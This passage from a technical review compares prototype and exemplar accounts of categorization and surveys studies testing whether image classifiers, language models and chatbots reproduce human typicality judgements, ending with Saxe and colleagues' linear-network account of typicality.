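|---|---|---|
| A | 1110 | 4.9 |
| A | 1010 | 3.3 |
| A | 1011 | 3.2 |
| A | 1101 | 4.8 |
| A | 0111 | 4.5 |
| B | 1100 | 5.5 |
| B | 0110 | 5.2 |
| B | 0001 | 3.9 |
| B | 0000 | 3.1 |

The critical cards are 1110 and 1010. Card 1110 differs from the A prototype in one feature and 1010 differs in two, so any model that adds up evidence feature by feature predicts that 1110 is at least as easy to learn as 1010. But if close neighbours are cards that differ in a single feature, 1110 has one in A (1010) and two in B (1100 and 0110), while 1010 has two in A and none in B.

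Medin and Schaffer's context model, the forerunner of Nosofsky's, multiplies similarities across features, so similarity falls exponentially with the number of mismatches. If one mismatch gives a similarity of 0.3, two give 0.09 and three give 0.027. With this value for every feature, the similarities of 1110 add up to 1.57 for A, including its match with itself, and 0.635 for B, so the model gives A 71%. For 1010 the totals are 1.654 and 0.297, which give A 85%. As the model predicts, people made more errors with 1110 (4.9 on average) than with 1010 (3.3).

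The learning errors are good evidence against a pure prototype account of this task, but weaker evidence about categories in general. Only 19 of the 32 people learned to sort all nine cards within the 16 rounds allowed, and a later test with confidence ratings showed no reliable difference between the two critical cards. Critics have also objected that experiments favouring exemplar models typically used about four items per category, with little to distinguish one category from another. Memorizing four or five cards is a sensible strategy when their average is such a poor guide, but people who learn what birds are see thousands of them.

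Nosofsky's work in 1986 and afterwards strengthened the case for the exemplar model by measuring similarity separately from categorization. In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, he first had people identify 16 stimuli individually. People presumably confused stimuli that looked alike, so he used a scaling program to turn the confusions into a map of how similar the stimuli were. Using the distances on this map, he accurately predicted with his exemplar model how people would sort the same stimuli in four different categorization tasks. The fit depended on assuming that people shift their attention between features to suit each task. This assumption is plausible, but it gives the model weights that can be adjusted from one task to the next, much like the adjustable feature weights that critics object to in Hampton's theory.

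More recent experiments suggest that people may use both prototypes and memories of individual examples. In *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova (2020) taught 29 people to tell apart two species of cartoon animal with eight features each. Every training animal differed from its species' prototype in two features. During learning, people labelled animals more accurately the closer the animals were to the prototype, as a prototype model predicts. They also labelled training animals more accurately (83% correct) than new animals at the same distance from the prototype (77%), a difference that a prototype model cannot produce.

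Bowman and colleagues fitted both models to each person's answers. In the first half of learning, the two models fitted about equally well for 66% of the people. By the final test, the prototype model fitted better for 66%, and training animals no longer had a reliable advantage over new ones. In brain scans during learning, activity followed the prototype model's predictions in some regions and the exemplar model's in others. Scans from the final test showed only the prototype pattern. The researchers had chosen training animals close to the prototypes, which encourages people to form an average, just as Medin and Schaffer's cards encouraged memorizing. Which model fits better in the laboratory seems to depend a good deal on the categories the experimenters build.

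### Ten thousand photographs

Photographs of birds don't come with a ready-made list of features, as cards and cartoon animals do. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*, used features from computer vision instead. To get human answers to predict, they collected the CIFAR-10H dataset, in which 2,570 people recruited online made 511,400 judgements of 10,000 photographs. Each person saw 200 photographs and chose one of ten labels for each: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck.

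The photographs are 32 pixels on a side, and Battleday and colleagues enlarged them to 160. On average, 95% of the answers matched the official label, and about a third of the photographs got the same answer from everyone. People disagreed strongly about only about 200 of the 10,000. Most of the confusion was between cats and dogs, horses and deer, or automobiles and trucks. Each photograph had about 50 judgements, so the models had to predict how people's answers would be spread over the ten labels as well as which label was the most popular.

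The researchers tried five sets of features. Two came from AlexNet and DenseNet, networks trained to label photographs in the same ten categories. AlexNet, the older design, labelled 82% of the test photographs correctly, and DenseNet labelled 93% correctly. A third set came from BiGAN, a network trained on images without labels. The other two were raw pixel values and histograms of oriented gradients, a hand-designed description of local edges.

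They ran several prototype and exemplar models on each set. The prototype models used a weighted squared distance:

$$d(x,\mu_C) = \sum_k \frac{(x_k-\mu_{C,k})^2}{\sigma_{C,k}^2}$$

A large $\sigma_{C,k}$ makes feature $k$ count for less. The simplest version treats all features alike, the linear version has one weight per feature, shared across categories, and the quadratic version has separate weights for each category, which lets the boundaries curve. For DenseNet's 456 features, the quadratic version has 4,560 weights. Battleday and colleagues fitted these weights to the human answers and guarded against spurious matches with cross-validation, which tests a model on photographs left out of the fitting. The exemplar models compared each photograph with 1,000 stored members per category, and one version also had a fitted attention weight for each feature.

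The choice of features mattered much more than the choice of model. Prototype and exemplar models both predicted people's answers well from AlexNet's and DenseNet's features, and both did poorly with pixels, edge descriptions or BiGAN's features. The number of features doesn't explain this, because DenseNet has about as many as the edge description. Only AlexNet and DenseNet had been trained with the category labels. This fits the penguin example, in which adding feathers to the feature space changed the label under both models, but switching models without a stored penguin did not.

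DenseNet's softmax output already predicted people's answers well, particularly for photographs that people agreed on. The fitted models improved on it mainly where people disagreed. The best prototype model predicted people's second most common answer 3% better than DenseNet's output and 2% better than the exemplar model. Some of the gain over DenseNet must come from fitting the weights to human answers, since DenseNet was trained only on the official labels. The number of weights alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because a comparison that penalized models for extra weights gave much the same results.

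Prototype models with fitted weights did about as well as exemplar models in all five feature spaces, which decades of laboratory work gave little reason to expect. An earlier paper by the same team, *Modeling Human Categorization of Natural Images Using Deep Feature Representations* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017), used 302,778 judgements of whether a photograph showed a bird or a plane. In that study, an exemplar model came first, with several prototype models close behind. The 2019 preprint of the larger study claimed that prototypes outperformed exemplars, but the published version claimed only comparable performance. The differences are small enough for the order to change with the dataset and the versions compared, so the safest reading is that the two perform equally well.

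Simulations suggest one explanation for the tie between prototype and exemplar models. Battleday and colleagues generated artificial categories, ranging from single well-separated clusters to categories of two clusters each, and varied the number of features and training items. When complicated categories had few features, exemplar models outperformed prototype models as the number of training items increased. Most of the laboratory studies that favoured exemplar models were done under these conditions. When the same kinds of categories had many features, both models did equally well given enough training items. There are many more ways to separate two groups with a flat boundary in hundreds of dimensions than in one or two. For example, a flat boundary may easily group a penguin with the songbirds in 456 dimensions even if no single cut could do so on one axis.

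AlexNet and DenseNet also give prototype models a built-in advantage. Training shaped their features so that the last layer could separate the categories with flat boundaries, and prototype models do well in such a space. Training can even draw the members of each class towards their average, which makes the average a better summary of the class. Battleday and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that prototype models also did as well as exemplar models on pixels and edge descriptions, which weren't designed for flat boundaries. This reply is only partly convincing, because both models predicted people's judgments poorly from those features, so their tie is weak evidence about how people categorize. The simulations are better support because they don't depend on trained features.

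The judgements also come from a test in which most of the hard cases may have been typical category members. People hesitated over photographs partly because low resolution had removed details, and a sparrow is just as typical a bird in a blurred photograph as in a sharp one. The experiment did not hold back any subclass, so it does not show how well either model would predict people's answers for a kind of bird that the model had not stored.

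### Predicting which picture is most typical

Inbar and Golan tested the models on typicality itself. They reused an experiment by Günther and colleagues (2023) in which people saw five photographs from one category and picked the most and the least typical. Between 30 and 33 people judged each set. Inbar and Golan kept the 785 of the 1,500 categories in which all five photographs clearly belonged, so people were most likely judging typicality rather than membership. Including the other categories didn't change the overall results.

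The researchers combined three models (prototype, exemplar and decision-bound) with features from five vision transformers, a type of image network that differs in design from AlexNet and DenseNet, making 15 combinations. One transformer was trained to classify ImageNet photographs, CLIP and SLIP were trained with images and text, and SimCLR and DINOv2 were trained with images alone. The prototype model scored a photograph by its closeness to the category's average, the exemplar model by how densely the category's stored members surrounded it, and the decision-bound model by its logit. The stored members came from ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with many more categories.

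Each combination gives the five photographs scores $v_1$ to $v_5$. To turn these into predictions, Inbar and Golan assumed that people prefer pairs with a large gap between the two photographs. The probability that someone picks photograph $i$ as the most typical and photograph $j$ as the least typical is

$$P(i,j) = \frac{e^{v_i - v_j}}{\sum_{k \neq l} e^{v_k - v_l}}$$

There are 20 possible pairs, so a random guess gets both choices right 5% of the time. The best combination, the prototype model with features from the ImageNet classifier, was right 15.3% of the time. Because people don't agree perfectly, predicting one person's choices from everyone else's succeeds 32.75% of the time, a realistic upper limit for any model called the noise ceiling. The best combination's improvement over chance was a little over a third of the difference between chance and this ceiling.

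The leading combination's advantage over the alternatives was not consistently significant, and no combination beat all the others. Inbar and Golan showed that the 15 combinations make distinguishable predictions by simulating human answers from one combination at a time and testing all 15 on them. Only the combination that had produced the answers reached the noise ceiling, and it clearly beat the rest. If people's typicality judgements had closely followed any of the 15, that combination should have stood out in the experiment.

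The combinations disagree with one another but predict people's answers about equally well, which suggests that each captures a different part of people's behaviour. All of them miss most of that behaviour, and the problem could lie in the features, in how the models describe a category, or in both. Adjusting the weight of each feature to fit people's answers worked for Battleday and colleagues but brought no improvement on new data here. Inbar and Golan suspect that the dataset is the reason, since one set of five photographs per category leaves little to learn from.

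The decision-bound model was clearly the best of the three at labelling ImageNet-21K photographs correctly, but not at predicting typicality. Its weights separate one category from the others, and a photograph can lie far on the correct side of a boundary without being a good example of any category. The correlation that Lake and colleagues found between a classifier's scores and people's ratings could arise even if the network has nothing like a prototype, because typical members often lie well inside the boundary too.

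## Whether network scores follow human typicality ratings

If a network has learned "bird" as people know it, its score for "bird" should fall from robins to hawks to penguins, roughly as people's typicality ratings do. Researchers have tested this with four kinds of score. For image classifiers, they use the logit or probability of a label. For language models, they use the probability of a sentence such as "A robin is a bird", or the rating a chatbot gives when asked how typical a robin is. For both, they also use similarity in feature space. A network can match people on one of these scores but not on another.

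Most of the studies compare orders, because nobody expects a logit of 12 to correspond to a particular point on Rosch's seven-point scale. The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the number of places between item $i$'s position in people's order and its position in the network's, and there are $n$ items with no ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

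Suppose people rank five birds from most to least typical as robin, sparrow, hawk, duck, penguin, and a network ranks them as sparrow, robin, hawk, penguin, duck. Four birds are each one place off, so the Spearman rank correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The correlation is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated orders, and −1 for opposite orders.

### Bananas, pillows and teapots

Lake and colleagues ran an early test on photographs in 2015. They chose eight everyday objects from ImageNet's 1,000 labels and searched the web for 16 new pictures of each, since a network might give a photograph a high score just because it was trained on it. Each picture showed one large object from a standard angle with nothing in front of it, and the 16 varied as much as possible. Thirty people rated the pictures' typicality from 1 to 7, following Rosch and Mervis's instructions.

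The researchers compared these ratings with the scores of three ImageNet classifiers: OverFeat, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, a deeper network that made fewer labelling errors. As a baseline, they trained a linear classifier on counts of local edge patterns. The table gives the rank correlations of the ratings with the networks' softmax probabilities and with the baseline's scores.

| Category | OverFeat | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | Simple baseline |
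|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Bathtub | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Coffee mug | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Envelope | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Pillow | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Soap dispenser | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Table lamp | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Teapot | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.07 | −0.23 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

When Lake and colleagues split the raters into two random groups, the groups' average ratings correlated at 0.92, roughly the best any model could do. The networks fell well short, but nobody had trained them to predict typicality. The baseline's weak results suggest that a large set of labelled photographs isn't enough by itself, and that the features matter too.

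The networks' internal features support this. At each layer of OverFeat and AlexNet, the researchers averaged the features of each label's 1,300 training photographs to make a prototype, then measured how close each new picture was to it. The correlation between this closeness and people's ratings rose steadily from the early layers to the last, where it reached 0.67, the same as for the networks' own scores. Because the two measures predicted the ratings equally well, we can't tell from the ratings which better describes how people judge typicality. Inbar and Golan's later experiment, with more models and more categories, couldn't settle this either.

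Replacing the softmax probability with the logit made little difference, giving averages of 0.65 for OverFeat, 0.67 for AlexNet and 0.69 for GoogLeNet. This was a weak test of whether accounting for resemblance to other labels improves the match with human ratings. The probability drops when a picture also resembles another label, and people rate such items as less typical, but training had already pushed each logit down for pictures of other labels.

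The networks' scores did not reliably follow human typicality ratings for teapots. With only 16 pictures, a rank correlation below about 0.5 could plausibly be due to chance, and all three networks were well below that. Lake and colleagues did not explain why. With so few pictures, most differences between networks within a category, such as 0.74 against 0.48 for bathtubs, could also easily be noise.

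Bananas had some of the highest correlations, but people preferred yellow bananas without spots, while OverFeat scored a greenish plantain and a spotted banana about as highly. People may have been judging the pictures against an ideal in Barsalou's sense. Most real bananas have flaws, so a network trained on photographs of them is unlikely to score a perfect one much higher. The preference for standard white envelopes was also stronger in people's ratings than in OverFeat's scores.

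OverFeat's correlation for pillows was 0.67, the same as its average, even though it ranked couch pillows above bed pillows and people did the reverse. A network can thus correlate fairly well with human ratings for a category while consistently disagreeing with people about two kinds within it. The researchers' suggestion that ImageNet had too few bed pillows is plausible but untested. Testing it would have required training a network with more bed pillows, and they used only pretrained networks.

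### The probability of "bird"

Misra and colleagues had language models complete sentences such as "A robin is a" and measured only the probability of the category word, because a rare item name such as "ostrich" would lower the probability of the whole sentence regardless of what the model had learned about ostriches. For models released between 2018 and 2020, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, they compared these probabilities with Rosch's typicality ratings of 565 items.

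The correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.41. Larger models generally did better, except in one family. On average, the models also distinguished less sharply than people did between the more typical and less typical halves of each category.

A far simpler 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it using counts from Wikipedia, did nearly as well as some of the smaller neural language models. "A robin is a bird" has five words, so the 5-gram model's score for it can reflect how often Wikipedia contains that sequence or parts of it. Some of the agreement between language models and people may therefore come from simple word patterns.

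A language model may not treat a probable sentence as true. Misra and colleagues assumed that it does, but acknowledged that language models of the time were largely insensitive to negation. People also rarely write down what everyone knows, so a model trained to imitate text could give "A sparrow is a bird" a low probability.

Their second experiment was less open to these problems. The researchers tested whether models, like people, generalize more readily from robins than from penguins. They invented properties with nonsense words, such as "can dax", and measured how probable "All birds can dax" became after "Robins can dax". They built 12,180 such pairs. The models could not have memorized which birds dax, and the 5-gram model gave the same score whatever the first sentence was about, because it used only the previous four words, too few to include that subject.

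But a model might raise the probability of "can dax" just because the phrase appeared earlier. Misra and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with the wrong category in the conclusion and with the words of the first sentence shuffled. Together, these two controls accounted for 43% of the variation in the original scores. After the researchers subtracted the controls' effects, the correlations with typicality ranged from 0.27 to 0.45. These correlations are modest, but they are better evidence than the first experiment that typicality affects how the models use a category.

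### Fifty copies of each model

Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, objected that testing one model is like testing one person, who may be unusual. They repeated the sentence experiment with 50 altered copies of each model. They made each copy by switching off about a tenth of the model's neurons, chosen at random, and kept the same neurons off throughout the experiment.

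Across all the items, the copies' probabilities correlated with typicality less strongly than those of the original models. Roberts and colleagues concluded that studies of single models tend to overestimate the effect. This may be right, but some of the drop could come from damage to the copies rather than from anything unusual about the originals. Switching off neurons damages a model, and the correlations disappeared once Roberts and colleagues switched off more than half of them.

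Their analysis of separate categories is more informative than pooling all 565 items, as Misra and colleagues had done, because pooling mixes the differences between robins and penguins with differences between "bird" and "furniture" as words. Within categories, probability still rose with typicality in nearly every case, though "tool" showed no reliable effect in three of the models. In BERT, the link between probability and typicality was stronger for categories whose members appeared more often in the training text. The correlation between the strength of this link and word frequency was 0.7 across the ten categories, or 0.98 without tools and toys. The higher figure warrants caution because the researchers left out those two categories after seeing that they didn't fit.

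Roberts and colleagues also measured how much the copies disagreed about each item. If $\mu_i$ is the average probability that the copies gave to the category word for item $i$, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of those probabilities, their measure of uncertainty is

$$u_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}$$

They divided the spread by the average because the spread tended to shrink with the probabilities, which would otherwise have made the copies look more certain about unlikely answers.

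The results depended on how the models were trained. Copies of masked models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, which learn to fill in a hidden word from the words on both sides, gave more varied answers as items became less typical, whereas copies of causal models, such as GPT-2, which learn to predict the next word from the words before it, gave more varied answers as items became more typical. Roberts and colleagues suggest that people seldom state the obvious in the text GPT-2 learned from, so its copies had little basis for completing "A sparrow is a" the same way. They couldn't check this because GPT-2's training data wasn't available.

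Both kinds of model gave higher probabilities to typical members, but certainty rose with typicality only in masked models. Certainty here was measured as agreement between damaged copies of a network, which isn't the same as a single network's confidence in its answer. Still, the results show that two models can both rank a category's members somewhat like people do while differing in another respect that matters for human typicality.

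### Similarity in feature space

Language models also represent words as lists of numbers, often called embeddings, so researchers can measure typicality as closeness in a model's feature space, much as they do with pictures. Vemuri and colleagues did this in 2024 for eight language and ten vision architectures, some in several sizes. For each of 27 categories, they averaged the embeddings of its members to make a prototype $\mu$, then measured the cosine similarity between each member $x$ and the prototype:

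$$\cos(x,\mu) = \frac{x \cdot \mu}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert\mu\rVert}$$

This measure compares the directions of the two lists and ignores their lengths. For the vision models, the researchers took several pictures of each kind of thing, replaced most of the backgrounds with plain white, and averaged the pictures' features. They compared both sets of results with how many people had named each member when listing the category, not with typicality ratings.

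The best language model, a small one called MiniLM, had an average correlation of 0.43. GloVe, a much older method that gives each word one fixed embedding, reached 0.42. The vision models had much lower correlations. The best, a large vision transformer, reached 0.15, and AlexNet reached 0.14.

AlexNet's average of 0.67 in Lake and colleagues' experiment does not necessarily contradict Vemuri and colleagues' results, because the two studies made different comparisons. Lake and colleagues compared AlexNet's scores with people's ratings of the same pictures, and AlexNet had a label for each category. Vemuri and colleagues compared kinds of bird with one another, using human data about words. ImageNet gives narrow classes of bird separate labels, so training rewarded their vision models for telling those classes apart and did little to make them place typical birds near the centre of the bird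 category.

The choice of pictures matters too. In a pilot with one vision model and the category "bird", Vemuri and colleagues picked one random picture for each kind of bird and repeated this 100 times. The correlation with human typicality ratings ranged from −0.25 to 0.47 depending on the pictures. Averaging several pictures per bird gave 0.24. The white backgrounds may also have hurt the vision models, which had learned from ordinary photographs.

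Vemuri and colleagues then combined language and vision models, and the best pair, MiniLM with AlexNet, reached 0.50. Pictures may add something that text lacks, but part of the gain was guaranteed. The researchers fitted each model's weight to the human data for each category, and adding a second predictor can't make such a fit worse.

Their results for the vision-language model CLIP bear more directly on labelling. Its text embeddings gave a correlation of 0.41 and its picture embeddings gave 0.26, better than any model trained only on images. But the correlation was only 0.10 when the researchers scored pictures by how well CLIP matched them to the category's name, which is the kind of score CLIP uses to label a picture. A network's features can therefore contain information about typicality that has little influence on the scores it uses to choose a label.

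In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 language models, with up to 72 billion parameters each, on 1,049 items in 34 categories from the classic studies by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg. They clustered the items by their embeddings, and the clusters matched people's categories fairly well. The average score at each model's best layer was about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

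The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues compared people's typicality ratings with the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an item and its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird". The correlation was below 0.15 for most of the models built to generate text, including the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. BERT reached 0.38, although it is far smaller than many of them. The layers that separated categories best did worse on typicality than the input layer. The researchers concluded that language models capture the boundaries between categories but miss much of the structure within them.

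The conclusion is stronger than the method supports. The main results come from the input layer, where each word has a fixed embedding before the model processes any context. A text-generating model may compute how a robin relates to birds in later layers, and it need not store the result as a small angle between two words. The researchers did test later layers, but they chose the layer that best separated categories, which may not be the layer that best reflects typicality. They also needed access to the models' internal values, so they could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. Their results are good evidence of how these models arrange words, but weaker evidence of how the models would answer a question about robins.

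### Asking the model for a rating

The simplest method is to ask the model for typicality ratings, as Rosch asked people. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Heyman and Heyman (2024) found ChatGPT's ratings comparable to those of human participants, with values of 0.60 to 0.64. These values are well above any obtained from sentence probabilities or embeddings.

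*Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model* (Gupta, Haarer and colleagues, 2025) tested typicality ratings in five languages from GPT-4o-mini, a small chatbot model that newer ones have since overtaken. The researchers told the model to answer as a 35-year-old living in the relevant country, explained typicality, and asked it to rate items from 1 to 10. They averaged ten ratings per item and compared the resulting order with how often native speakers had named the items. The table shows the average correlation over eight categories, including animals, fruit and vehicles, along with outside estimates of each language's share of the training text for GPT-4o, the larger model in the family.

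| Language | People who named the items | Estimated share of training text | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 200 students | 2.9% | 0.74 |
| English | 246 adults | 28% | 0.69 |
| German | 20 people, with no time limit | 1.8% | 0.46 |
| Spanish | 284 students | 2.8% | 0.44 |
| Portuguese | more than 300 children | 2.3% | 0.17 |

The amount of training text doesn't explain the pattern. French has about a tenth as much training text as English but a slightly higher correlation, while Spanish has nearly as much text as French but a far lower correlation. Differences in the human data probably matter more, at least for Portuguese, where the lists came from children as young as three. There is no reason to expect a model that answers like an adult to match those lists.

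The human data also differed between countries. Gupta and colleagues compared the speakers' five lists, using only items that appeared in all of them. French and English speakers ordered the items similarly, with an average correlation of 0.71, while the lowest correlation between two languages was 0.25. For professions, the median correlation between languages was slightly negative. Some of this is noise, because some categories had as few as six shared items. Still, there may be no single human order for a network to match.

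A chatbot's direct ratings may reflect text about typicality in its training data, a problem the other measures mostly avoid. Textbooks explain that robins are typical birds and penguins aren't, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o-mini's training data may have included lists like the published ones they used for comparison. The low correlation for Spanish, whose list came out in 2015, suggests that the model didn't simply reproduce every available list. But even if the model hadn't memorized any lists, its ratings would show only that it can report which members people find typical, not that typicality affects how it labels anything.

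Pedrotti and colleagues ruled out memorized lists by collecting their own data in 2023 and not releasing it before they tested the models. They asked 365 Italian speakers to name kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, pasta and drinking glasses, then gave the same task to six language models and two vision-language models. Only 24% of the best model's five most readily produced kinds matched people's top five. That model did better than usual on dogs, matching people on the Labrador, German shepherd and golden retriever, but it listed the beagle and Siberian husky where people had the dachshund and chihuahua. The models also made up some kinds, such as a "white Scotch fir".

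Pedrotti and colleagues followed this with a simpler test. For each category, they took the kind that came to people's minds most readily and the one that came least readily, for example a glass tumbler and a shot glass. They put each into the sentence "X is a type of Y" and checked whether the model gave the sentence with the more readily named kind a higher average probability per word. Guessing would be right half the time. The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, was right in 73% of cases where people had named up to five kinds, but in only 61% where they had named more than ten. On these larger categories, five of the eight models did worse than guessing.

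These results look much weaker than the direct ratings, but the tasks differ. Kinds of dog resemble one another more than kinds of animal do, so there may be less difference in typicality to detect. The sentence test also includes the name of the kind in the score, so a common name can make a sentence more probable regardless of how typical the kind is. Misra and colleagues designed their measure to avoid this problem. Pedrotti and colleagues didn't ask the models for ratings, so we can't tell from their data whether ratings would have matched people's just as well on an unpublished list.

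### When the picture contradicts the category

People who know that lions have manes can still see that a lioness has none. In *VISaGE*, Frank and Allaway (2025) tested whether vision-language models can likewise distinguish what is generally true of a category from what a particular picture shows. They collected 1,601 pictures of exceptions to general statements about 171 categories and matched them with the same number of ordinary pictures. The exceptions include lionesses and three-legged cats.

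In one experiment, models saw a picture and answered a yes-or-no question about the category in general, such as "Do lions have manes?" The answer is yes whatever the picture shows, but the models were less accurate when it showed a lioness than when it showed a lion with a mane. They also did worse on "Do lionesses have manes?" when the picture showed a male lion, though the drop was smaller. The pictures thus interfered with the models' answers to questions they could otherwise answer.

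In the other experiment, the models answered questions about the animal in the picture, such as "Does this lion have a mane?" Most were less accurate for exceptions than for ordinary pictures, as expected if general knowledge about lions overrode what the picture showed. Replacing "lion" with "lioness" in the question was of limited help. But four models were more accurate for exceptions, and Frank and Allaway suggest that these models treat the question itself as a hint that something about the picture is unusual.

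A simpler possible explanation is a bias towards one answer. The correct answer is yes for ordinary pictures and no for exceptions, so a model biased towards "yes" will do worse on exceptions, and one biased towards "no" will do better, even if it has learned nothing about lions. The first experiment avoids this problem because the correct answer stays the same when the picture changes. It is therefore more convincing, and it supports the researchers' view that the picture interferes with general knowledge more than general knowledge interferes with the picture.

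Frank and Allaway chose each exception in this dataset because it lacks a particular property, and they didn't collect typicality ratings. Some exceptions may therefore be typical members of their category, since a three-legged cat may be a typical cat in every other way. This means the experiments can't show that the models' accuracy follows typicality. They do show a weakness that a correlation with ratings would miss. A model could rank lions and lionesses by typicality as people do and still answer a question about all lions as if it were about the individual lion it was given.

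### Frequency, difficulty and the order of the members

Word frequency is an obvious alternative explanation for the language results. If typical members had common names, and models gave higher scores to common names, the scores would follow people's ratings even in a model that had learned nothing about birds. A partial correlation tests this by estimating how closely two quantities $x$ and $y$ would agree if a third, $z$, stayed constant:

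$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

At least for BERT, the frequency of item names seems to explain very little of the model's agreement with Rosch's typicality ratings. Roberts and colleagues found no correlation between an item's typicality and its frequency in the training text, and a correlation of only −0.08 between its frequency and BERT's probabilities. With those values, a correlation of 0.4 between typicality and a model's scores would stay at 0.4 after controlling for frequency. If typicality and the scores each had a correlation of 0.5 with frequency, the partial correlation would be (0.4 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.2, half the original figure.

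This problem is more likely to affect the results of Vemuri and colleagues and of Gupta and colleagues, because naming data depend partly on how common the names are.

A different kind of frequency is how often text calls a robin a bird. The 5-gram model's results suggest that this frequency contributes to model scores. It may also contribute to people's judgements, through what Barsalou called frequency of instantiation. If so, the model and people would agree partly for the same reason.

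Image classifiers raise a similar problem, because a picture that is hard to recognize, perhaps because of poor lighting or an odd angle, could get both a lower rating from people and a lower score from a network. Lake and colleagues reduced this risk by using clear, standard views, and the baseline's low correlations suggest that simple properties of the pictures aren't enough to produce the effect. But an object's own shape or colour can also make it hard to recognize. One of their networks preferred the label "bucket" for a blue coffee mug and "dining table" for a red bathtub. Researchers could try to separate difficulty from typicality by controlling for how quickly people name each picture. This might also remove some of the effect of typicality, though, because typicality is part of the reason people name some pictures faster.

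Even a correlation that passes these checks concerns only one of the things typicality predicts in people. Misra and colleagues tested models on two typicality effects. Larger models came closer to people in completing "A robin is a", but size made almost no difference to how they extended new properties from robins to birds. Causal models were somewhat better than masked models of similar size at the second task but not at the first. If both results depended on a single human-like sense of typicality, we would expect them to improve together.

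A rank correlation also ignores how far apart the scores are. The invented network that labelled a penguin a seal still gave "bird" a higher probability for the robin than for the penguin. People would rank the two in the same order, so the rank correlation for the pair is perfect even though the network mislabelled the penguin.

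## How training treats common and rare members of a category

An image classifier's training data contain no typicality ratings, and training rewards it as much for labelling a penguin correctly as for labelling a robin correctly. The classifier's scores still partly follow people's typicality ratings. One likely reason is that common members of a category share many features, so adjusting the weights to label one robin correctly also helps with other songbirds. A rare member benefits less from these shared adjustments, but the network's errors on it also count in training, and a large network eventually fits it as well. A network trained only on labels could therefore end up with something like a prototype, built from what most members share, and something like stored exemplars for the members that share little.

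### An axis from fish to birds

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out how shared features could produce typicality. They studied deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but only multiply and add. Their network receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to output its properties, such as "can fly". With two layers of weights, $W^1$ and $W^2$, its prediction for an input $x$ is

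$$\hat{y} = W^2 W^1 x$$

What the network learns depends on a table of which items have which properties. A standard method called singular value decomposition splits such a table into separate patterns, and each pattern works as an axis, for example from fish to birds. An axis has a weight $u_m$ for each property, a coordinate $v_i$ for each item, and a strength $s$ that reflects how much of the table it accounts for. Saxe and colleagues define an item's typicality as its coordinate on the axis:

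$$v_i = \frac{1}{Ps}\sum_m u_m\, o^i_m$$

Here $o^i_m$ is the value of property $m$ for item $i$, and $P$ is the number of items. Like Rosch and Mervis's family resemblance score, this is a weighted sum of an item's properties, but here the weights depend on the whole table, including items from other categories.

An invented table of six animals shows how this works, with +1 for each property an animal has and −1 for each it lacks.

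| Animal | Feathers | Beak | Travels through the air | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0.46 |
| Sparrow | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0.46 |
| Penguin | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0.26 |
| Flying fish | −1 | −1 | +1 | −0.26 |
| Salmon | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.46 |
| Trout | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.46 |

The strongest axis gives feathers and beaks a weight of 0.657 each and flight a weight of 0.369. Feathers and beaks always occur together in this table, while flight only sometimes occurs with them. Since $Ps$ is 3.623, the robin's coordinate is (0.657 + 0.657 + 0.369) / 3.623, or 0.46, and the penguin's is (0.657 + 0.657 − 0.369) / 3.623, or 0.26. The most typical birds lie at the end of the axis because all their properties point towards birds, whereas one of the penguin's points towards fish. An item that is neither a bird nor a fish, such as a rose, would lie near zero.

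An item's coordinate also affects how strongly the network responds to it, because the axis adds $u_m s v_i$ to the prediction of property $m$. In the example, the bird-fish axis alone predicts feathers almost twice as strongly for a robin as for a penguin. A weaker axis, mostly about flight, makes up the difference, but the network learns it later because the time needed to learn an axis is roughly proportional to $1/s$.

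Until then, the network treats the penguin too much like other birds. When it has learned only the bird-fish axis, it predicts +0.35 for whether penguins can fly, although the correct value is −1. Saxe and colleagues describe the same effect with a salmon. Their network's prediction that a salmon can fly rises before it falls, because the network learns how animals differ from plants before it learns how birds differ from fish.

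### Why the extreme can also be the centre

In a prototype model, the most typical bird is the one closest to the average bird, not the one at the end of an axis. The two can be the same bird. For an item $x$ and a prototype $\mu$, the squared distance between them is

$$\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert\mu\rVert^2 - 2\,\mu\cdot x$$

If all items have the same length $\lVert x\rVert$, the item closest to the prototype $\mu$ also has the largest $\mu\cdot x$, meaning it lies farthest in the prototype's direction. All six animals in the table have the same length. The three birds average 1 for feathers, 1 for beak and 1/3 for flying. The robin lies 0.67 from this average and the penguin 1.33, so the prototype model also ranks the robin above the penguin.

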